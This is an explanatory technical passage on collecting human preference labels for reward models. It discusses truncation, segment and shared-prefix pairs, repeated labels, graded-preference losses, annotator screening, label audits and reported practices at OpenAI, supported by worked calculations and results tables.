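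A reward model trained only on pairs of equal length has no labels that show how additional length affects an answer's quality. During reinforcement learning, the language model can still write longer answers, and the reward model may score them inaccurately. Matching pairs by length also removes those in which the longer answer is better because it covers an important exception. Including some unmatched pairs would preserve this information, along with some of the length bias.

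Capping response length makes each comparison quicker, but its effect on reliability depends on where the responses differ. Shorter responses make order reversal more likely if the gap between them grows with every token, but less likely if the total gap stays the same. Asking the language model for a short answer is safer than cutting off a long one, because the cut may remove the conclusion.

Qi and colleagues measured what reward models lose when they train only on the openings of responses. They trained Gemma-2B models on four datasets, the last of which contains responses written by people, and tested them on RewardBench:

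| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

The first half of each response was enough on all four datasets, but accuracy in some categories changed much more than the totals did. When the Skywork model trained on the first 40% of each response, its accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on reasoning and fell from 81% to 70% on ordinary chat. The RLHFlow model's entire gain at 50% came from reasoning, where accuracy rose by 24 points. It is hard to see why a model would learn so much more from half an argument than from a whole one, so some of these changes may be differences between training runs.

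Truncation also reduces accuracy more for some qualities than for others. Reward models trained on only the first 20% of UltraFeedback responses lost 4 points of accuracy on truthfulness but 17 on instruction following. The start of a response may show that the writer knows the subject without showing whether the response meets every requirement in the prompt.

The labels in these experiments came from judgements of full responses. The results therefore suggest that reward models can learn from openings, but they don't show whether annotators could judge responses from their openings alone. Qi and colleagues also warn that training on truncated data may improve benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people value.

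Truncating responses removes the decisive error if it comes late. A proof can fail in its last step, a program can return the wrong variable, and an answer can refuse a dangerous request before fulfilling it. Suppose each pair differs by a single error that is equally likely to be anywhere in the text. Keeping only the first half of each response would remove the error from half the pairs, and annotators would have to guess on those, so a quarter of all labels would be wrong. By the earlier formula, making up for this would take four times as many labels. Each label would take half as long, but the total reading time would double.

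### Judging parts of a response

The theorems on segment feedback show that labelling each segment separately helps a lot when total rewards can be very high. For ordinary comparisons, segment labels can be either more or less efficient than whole-response labels, depending on the gap.

Suppose the quality gap between two responses is split evenly across five segments, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model when comparing each segment. The estimate of the total gap is then the sum of five estimates, each with its own error. The table shows how many segment labels it takes to match the precision of one whole-response label.

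| Total gap | Gap per segment | Segment labels per whole-response label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.01 |

At a total gap of 2, segment labelling requires about twice as much reading as whole-response labelling, even though each segment is only a fifth of the response. At a gap of 10, it saves a lot of work, but one whole-response label is already enough to show which response is better. For most pairs, segment labels are mainly useful for showing where the responses differ.

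Step labels did better than whole-solution labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but a reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment didn't measure whether people agree more about steps or how long they take to judge them. Solutions to mathematics problems also divide naturally into steps, unlike two independently written essays, where the third paragraph of one may cover a different subject from the third paragraph of the other.

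Annotators can avoid this mismatch by marking good or bad spans within a single response, but then they have to decide which words matter. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list the words that make a response harmless. Their sample answer for a refusal to misuse customer data lists "unethical", "use", "any", "better" and "addressed". "Unethical" is an obvious choice, but another annotator could easily leave out "use" and "any".

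Adding up segment judgements also assumes that people judge a segment only by the reward inside it. The researchers behind *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggest that people also consider where a segment starts and ends. They define a segment's regret as

regret = V(start) − (reward inside the segment + V(end)),

where V is the highest total reward still available from that point.

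Suppose the rest of an answer could earn at most 13 points. Segment A is a dull but correct definition that earns 3 points and leaves 10 available. Segment B is a vivid passage that earns 5 points but introduces a false premise, so everything after it can earn at most 2. A has a regret of 0 and B has a regret of 6. An annotator who looks ahead prefers A, but a reward model that compares only the rewards inside the segments would wrongly learn that A's words earned more than B's.

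Comparing whole responses avoids this problem. Both responses start from the same prompt, so their start values cancel, and nothing follows either one, so their end values are zero. Liu and colleagues use the same fact to derive their training objective.

A response can also fail even if each part is good. Five well-written paragraphs may all make the same point, or a correct explanation may answer a question the user didn't ask. Segment labels would miss these failures, so a collector who uses them still needs some judgements of the whole response.

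### Pairs that share a beginning

A collector can also ask annotators which whole response is better when the two responses differ in only one part. To make such a pair, a language model writes the beginning once and then continues it in two ways. The tokens in the shared beginning add the same amount to both summed scores, so their rewards cancel in the comparison.

Liu and colleagues mention two methods from 2024 for finding the important parts of responses while creating the data. Xie and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores several continuations from the same point. Lai and colleagues used models such as GPT-4 to mark the key steps in reasoning problems.

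The next table shows the possible benefit for two 200-token responses with a total gap of 10. As before, the token-reward range is 2, and the probabilities assume independent rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Tokens that differ in each response | Bound on order reversal | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.88 | 16% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.08% |

This works only if the important difference comes after the shared beginning. If the gap shrinks in proportion to the number of differing tokens, the bound gets worse. A poorly chosen branching point may produce two continuations of nearly equal quality, which annotators can't rank reliably. With a well-chosen point, annotators also have less to read. If the first 150 tokens are the same, they read 250 instead of 400.

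If most differences lie in the openings, as Qi and colleagues argue, giving both responses the same opening removes much of what annotators could compare. It also gives the reward model no information about which opening is better. If every comparison is between responses with the same opening, adding 5 points to the score of every response with a particular opening leaves all the margins unchanged. The dataset therefore needs some pairs with different openings.

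### Limiting fluctuation in token rewards

In the appendix of TIS-DPO, Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the range of token rewards within each response while keeping a sufficient expected difference in reward between responses. A collector can try to ensure that difference by estimating it with a reward model. Limiting the range within a response is harder because nobody observes the reward of a single token.

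Of the three estimators in TIS-DPO, only the one that uses contrasting prompts works before annotation, because the other two train on pairs that already have labels. It also agreed least with GPT-4 when Liu and colleagues checked how highly each estimator ranked the words that GPT-4 had picked out as important. Its average percentile was 69, compared with 78 for the fine-tuned version and 88 for the DPO version. Random weights would give about 50.

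The estimates also depend on a token's position. In long responses, whether chosen or rejected, the weights tend to increase toward the end, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of systematic bias. A collector who filtered out responses with a wide estimated range would therefore tend to discard long ones, regardless of quality.

The estimated range also depends on the limits set for token rewards. TIS-DPO normally limits them to between −0.5 and 1.5, so no response can have a range above 2. Liu and colleagues also tested limits of −4 and 8, which allow a range of up to 12. For the same two 200-token responses with a per-token gap of 0.2, changing the range from 2 to 12 raises the bound from 0.14 to 0.95.

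Even perfect estimates of token rewards would be a poor basis for rejecting responses, because an answer with one serious error among good sentences has a wide range of token rewards, and a reward model needs such examples to learn to recognise the error. Giving both responses the same beginning is a more practical way to reduce irrelevant variation. The rewards of the shared tokens cancel out, so nobody has to estimate them, and the error can still appear in one of the two continuations.

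## Repeated labels, graded answers and checks on annotators

After choosing the pairs, a collector has to decide how many annotators should label each one. If three annotators label a pair independently and each is wrong with probability ε = 0.25, their majority label is wrong 15.6% of the time. With five annotators, this falls to 10.4%. The collector could instead spend the same budget on labeling three or five times as many pairs once each.

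### Three labels on one pair or one label on three pairs

Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the error in a reward model's parameters is proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√N), where N is the number of pairs. The table compares five ways to use 3,000 labels when each label is wrong with probability 0.25.

| Use of the labels | Pairs for training | Wrong labels | 1/((1 − 2ε)√N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per pair | 3,000 | 25% | 0.037 |
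| Majority of three | 1,000 | 15.6% | 0.046 |
| Majority of five | 600 | 10.4% | 0.051 |
| Two, plus a third if they disagree | 1,263 | 15.6% | 0.041 |
| Two, dropping pairs on which they disagree | 938 | 10% | 0.041 |

With a fixed number of labels, labelling new pairs once is better than taking a majority of three labels per pair, at every flip rate ε. A majority of three raises a = 1 − 2ε to a(3 − a²)/2. This multiplies a by (3 − a²)/2, which is at most 1.5, when ε is close to one half. Having only a third as many pairs makes the bound √3 ≈ 1.73 times larger, so the vote never makes up for the lost pairs. Larger panels don't help either, because the gain from k votes is always below √k.

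Voting is inefficient partly because it treats a 2–1 split like a unanimous vote. It also exaggerates the reward gap between two responses. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model on a pair with a gap of 1, 73% of single labels favour the better response, but 82% of three-person majorities do. A reward model trained on the majorities would learn a gap of 1.53. Training on all three labels separately avoids this.

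These figures are calculated from an upper bound, not measured on reward models. The calculation is based on the assumptions that annotators make independent errors, that each new pair is as informative as the last, and that a label costs the same whether the pair is new or already labeled.

The last assumption often fails. Suppose preparing a new pair costs as much as p labels. At a flip rate of ε = 0.25, three labels per pair become the better choice once p exceeds about 1.25. This threshold is about 4.1 at ε = 0.1 and falls toward 0.6 as ε approaches 0.5. If labels cost five cents each and ε = 0.25, three labels per pair are therefore better when a pair costs more than about six cents to prepare. A pair with an expert-written prompt would easily cost more than that, but one with a prompt from a chat log and two machine-written responses might not.

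Errors may also be concentrated in certain pairs. When most annotators share a mistake, as in the earlier example of length bias, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single label. Extra labels do help with careless mistakes, so a collector who can find the affected pairs should collect extra labels for those pairs instead of for the whole dataset.

Some repeated labels are needed just to measure the noise. If two people label each of 500 pairs and agree on 62.5% of them, the agreement formula gives a flip rate of 25%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. This takes only 500 extra labels, but the estimate includes ordinary disagreement about close pairs as well as careless flips.

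### Strength of preference and written reasons

An annotator who has read two long responses usually knows more than which one is better. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators from the data-labelling company Scale AI judged each pair. They first scored both responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then called one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" and explained why in writing.

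Annotators could not declare a tie, although they could say that neither response was valid. The researchers wanted to discourage people from avoiding a choice and make them look for small differences. Annotators did find differences that the scores missed, as 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still showed a preference for one response.

The drawback is that annotators who see no difference must still choose a response, and they may do so out of habit. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and the gap was especially large among slight preferences. The researchers note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, so the gap could reflect a real difference in quality. Showing the responses in a random order to each annotator would separate the two explanations.

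The researchers then removed outlying labels. For each pair, they kept the three most similar grades and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three grades were too far apart. They also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, which were 22% of the samples. For example, two slight preferences for A and one for B average to a third of a grade, which rounds to zero. After these steps, 7,118 pairs remained.

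Agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's κ, was 0.489 for the raw grades. Removing outliers and widely split pairs raised it to 0.843, and then removing near-ties raised it to 0.878. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take the first increase as evidence that removing outliers is effective. But as with HelpSteer3-Preference, this kind of filtering would raise κ even if the removed labels were correct.

Written reasons were less useful for training. The researchers trained a language model to compare two responses and name the better one. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench when it learned to write out the annotators' reasons first, and 90.0% when it learned only the final choice. They suggest that a model may learn less from free-form explanations than from working out for itself why a response is better. Writing reasons could still make annotators read more carefully, but the experiment doesn't test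 that because all the annotators had to write them.

### How a grade enters the loss

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores the strength of a preference. Researchers have changed it in several ways to include this information. If Δ is the reward margin in favour of the response that the annotator preferred, three common versions are

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m),

scaled loss = −m log σ(Δ),

soft-label loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

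Here m is a number that grows with the grade, such as 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". The soft label p is a target probability, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better". The margin loss requires a wider gap for stronger preferences. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating strongly preferred pairs in the data. The soft-label loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals p, so training stops widening the gap once it reaches log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 for p = 0.75 and 2.94 for p = 0.95.

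These choices change how much influence a mistaken grade has. For a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly with a margin of 1, the table shows how strongly a new label pushes that margin, calculated from the slopes of the losses.

| Loss | Correct, "slightly better" | Correct, "much better" | Flipped, "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.27 up | 0.27 up | 0.73 down |
| Margin | 0.50 up | 0.88 up | 0.98 down |
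| Scaled | 0.27 up | 0.81 up | 2.19 down |
| Soft label | 0.02 up | 0.22 up | 0.68 down |

With the scaled loss, a flipped "much better" label does three times as much damage as with the ordinary loss. The scaled loss is worth using only if annotators are rarely wrong when they express a strong preference. That seems plausible, since people in the small repetition experiment described earlier were more consistent about strong preferences than slight ones.

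Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the first three losses on their filtered data, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The ordinary and margin losses both reached 91.5% on RewardBench, and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. When training started from a model that could already predict helpfulness scores, the ordinary, margin and scaled losses reached 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%. The scaled loss led both times, but only by about a point. RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, so random variation in which pairs were chosen can by itself move a score near 92% by about half a point.

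A model that only predicted the helpfulness scores, without using comparisons, still reached 93.0%. The researchers conclude that the format of the annotations matters less than using all the information in them. But in early experiments, preferences derived from the scores were comparatively poor training data for Bradley-Terry models.

### Learning the boundaries between grades

Someone has to choose the values of m or p by hand, and different annotators may use "slightly better" for quite different gaps. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries between grades from the data. Their model assumes that the reward gap, plus some random variation, falls into one of several intervals, and that the annotator reports the corresponding grade. The probability that the grade is k or lower is

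P(grade ≤ k) = σ(upper boundary of grade k − reward gap).

Suppose the boundaries for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" begin at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with mirrored boundaries on the other side and a tie in the middle. For two responses with a reward gap of 1 in favour of A, the model predicts these answers:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| A is much better | 12% |
| A is better | 26% |
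| A is slightly better | 24% |
| Tie | 20% |
| B is better, at any strength | 18% |

Training adjusts the boundaries and the reward model together to make the observed grades as likely as possible. It also needs a penalty on large boundaries, because once the model fits every grade correctly, scaling up all the rewards and boundaries by the same factor always lowers the loss, and they would otherwise grow without limit.

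The researchers trained three language models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Mirrored boundaries had an average RewardBench score of 78.5% across the six combinations, compared with 76.8% for the scaled loss, 75.4% for the margin loss and 73.8% for soft labels. The method came first in three of the six combinations on RewardBench and in four on a second benchmark, RM-Bench. It therefore helps on average, but far from consistently. The main comparison doesn't include the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

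A separate comparison does include it. With Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2, the ordinary loss produced 433 errors on RewardBench and the new method 282. The average margin on wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues take this drop to mean that the remaining errors are on ambiguous pairs. But the penalty also limits the scale of the rewards, which shrinks the wrong margins even if the ranking stays the same. Dividing each wrong margin by the model's typical margin would have controlled for this. The error counts are also puzzling, because 282 errors in 2,985 pairs would mean about 91% accuracy, while the same method's average score for this model and dataset was 84.3%.

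The noise tests are encouraging but mild. In one, the researchers moved grades up or down by one level. Even when they did this to every label, the RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without noise. But on a seven-level scale with a tie in the middle, a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The test shows that the method tolerates differences in how annotators use the scale, but it doesn't show whether the method tolerates flipped labels.

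In the other test, they replaced labels with random grades. Performance matched the clean result with 25% of labels replaced, and the model still learned something useful with 50% replaced. Three of the seven grades favour the wrong response, so these rates correspond to flipping about 11% and 21% of the labels. Wu's reward models, which didn't use grades, also lost little accuracy at such rates.

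### Comparing two preferences

Annotators could avoid grades altogether by saying which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose this as a way to set margins. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B and C to D, and says that the first preference is stronger. Training then uses the current reward gap between C and D as the margin m for A and B:

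loss = −log σ((r(A) − r(B)) − (r(C) − r(D))).

The researchers treat the second gap as a constant during the update. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by reversing the preference for C over D. They also limit the size of this gap and compute it from a slowly changing copy of the model, because training was unstable without these measures.

Each comparison matches two response pairs, and only the pair with the stronger preference contributes to the loss. If researchers match the pairs at random, a pair whose preference is stronger than 90% of the others contributes in about 90% of its comparisons, and one stronger than only 10% contributes in about 10%. Close pairs, where labels are least reliable, therefore have less influence.

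The experiments trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO, first on comparisons derived from UltraFeedback's scores. Random matching gave a length-controlled win rate of 14.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 11.7% for ordinary DPO and 12.4% for DPO with margins taken directly from the scores. Accuracy on test pairs stayed at 71%. Matching every preference with two weaker ones instead raised accuracy to 80%, but the resulting text was less preferred. Chittepu and colleagues think the model learned the weak preferences at the expense of the strong ones.

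They then took 5,000 preferences and asked GPT-4.1-mini which were stronger. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 11.1% with random matching, 10.4% with score-based margins and 7.7% with ordinary DPO. The first two are too close to tell apart, since each has an uncertainty of more than a point. Accuracy on RewardBench was about the same for every method, so the gains were more in the generated text than in the ability to rank responses.

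These experiments did not have people compare preferences. The comparison may be difficult when the texts are long, because the annotator has to keep two prompts and four responses in mind. Asking for it right after the annotator has judged both pairs would save most of the extra reading.

### Screening annotators

A collector can detect careless annotators by mixing in questions with known answers. Suppose each annotator gets 20 such questions, and anyone with more than five mistakes has to leave. The chance of passing depends on the annotator's error rate:

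| Error rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 25% | 62% |
| 50% (guessing) | 2% |

This test removes almost everyone who guesses but keeps most people who are wrong a quarter of the time. If a fifth of annotators guess and the rest mislabel 10% of pairs, the test lowers the overall error rate from 18% to just over 10%. By the earlier factor 1/(1 − 2ε)², the data needed then falls from about 2.4 times to 1.6 times what error-free labels would require.

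Known answers are easiest to find for pairs with an obvious winner, so they are a poor measure of how well annotators judge close pairs. Removing annotators who disagree with the answer key on questions of taste would lower measured disagreement by excluding people with different preferences. Instructions can help with some of these cases, for example by stating how much an unsupported claim should count against a response. Part of the agreement then comes from the instructions, and the labels reflect the choices of whoever wrote those instructions.

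Questions with known answers can also reveal a length bias that annotators share, which repeated labels can't. The longer response should be better in half of these questions and the shorter one in the other half. A hundred answers to each kind, pooled across annotators, would usually be enough to detect a bias as large as the one in the earlier length-bonus example.

Some indirect evidence suggests that careful data collection improves reward models. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite a comparison in which Llama-3-70B reward models trained on Anthropic's dialogues, OpenAssistant or the first HelpSteer dataset scored at most 60% on RewardBench's harder chat pairs, while a model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the annotators can't account for all of the difference.

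### Auditing labels with a second person or a model

An audit by a second person works best if that person doesn't see the first label. Participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment often justified a choice they hadn't made, which suggests that an auditor who sees a recorded choice may accept it too readily. Showing the auditor the first annotator's written reason has the same disadvantage, although the reason can help settle a disagreement after the audit.

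Reward models can help identify which labels to check. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogues, each with the data in a different order. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average reward margin across the ten models was negative, meaning that they scored the rejected response higher on average even though they had trained on the opposite label. One of these pairs was for a question about how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response was only "That's a tough one", while the rejected one gave several sensible strategies.

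The researchers checked the method by having GPT-4 label the validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest average margins, 54.4% in the group with margins closest to zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest margins. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the training data with the lowest average margins did worse than chance. This is good evidence that the average margin finds labels that contradict the rest of the data. However, GPT-4 and the reward models may both overrate long responses, so annotators could have been right to choose the shorter answer in some of these pairs.

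Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the average margin to correct the labels automatically. One version turns the margin into a soft label, p = σ(average margin). The pair about studying had an average margin of −5.86, which gives p = 0.003 and in effect reverses the label. A pair with an average margin near zero gets a p near one half, so training keeps the scores of its two responses close together.

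Having a second person relabel the suspicious pairs would be safer than reversing their labels automatically, and it could cost less than collecting new pairs. Suppose 25% of all labels are wrong, and a model flags a fifth of the pairs, of which 60% have wrong labels. If a second annotator with a 25% error rate relabels the flagged pairs, the overall error rate falls to 18%. A budget of 3,000 labels then covers 2,500 pairs, because 500 of them are labeled twice. If we treat every pair as having the average error rate, the formula at the start of this section gives 0.031, compared with 0.037 for 3,000 pairs labeled once. The gain disappears if the flagged pairs are just hard or misleading, because the second annotator would then make the same mistakes as the first.

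Models are less dependable at checking labels or responses against a long list of guidelines. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked AI judges whether responses broke a rule. One response told a user that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking a rule about regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when the same rule was part of a much larger set. All the models they tested became less consistent as the number of rules grew, nearly always by becoming more lenient.

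An auditor could check one guideline at a time, but false alarms would add up. If each check wrongly flags 2% of good responses, and the checks are independent, 20 checks will flag about a third of good responses. Liao and colleagues found that clearer rules and more training made judges more consistent, while prompting them to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help.

### How OpenAI's contractors rate responses

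*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report from September 2026 that drew on leaked documents, said OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. For each task, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, and then rates and critiques a set of responses. One guide describes an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is clear, natural and suitably warm.

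The French technology site Clubic reports that about a hundred contractors rate responses, with four responses in each task. They note at least three points on which the responses do or don't match the intended behaviour, then rate each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justify their ratings in writing. They must be especially careful with medical, legal and financial answers that lack sources.

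Four ratings give up to six pairwise preferences, and a contractor who rates everything a point too low still gives the right differences. But the six preferences are not independent, since misreading one response affects three of them. Equal ratings can also hide a preference, as they often did in HelpSteer2-Preference. It is unclear from the reports whether OpenAI turns the ratings into pairs, trains a reward model on them directly, or does something else.

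If language models write the responses and users supply the prompts, a new task costs OpenAI little more than a second rating of an old one. Contractors are paid more than $50 an hour, so most of the cost is their reading time, which is about the same for new and repeated tasks. On cost grounds, OpenAI would then do better to collect ratings of new conversations than repeated ratings, apart from the repeats needed to measure errors. It isn't known how many contractors rate the same responses.

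Changing instructions may also add noise. A reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Two careful contractors working in different weeks could therefore rate the same response differently. Tom's Hardware also reports that contractors don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. A contractor who follows the instructions perfectly could thus give a high rating to a confident but subtly false answer, and a second contractor would probably agree.

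The reports give no agreement rates and no results from known-answer questions or audits, so they can't support an estimate of OpenAI's flip rate. Written justifications and hourly pay make pure guessing less likely than in anonymous crowdwork at five cents a label, but they don't show how often a contractor picks the worse of two good answers.
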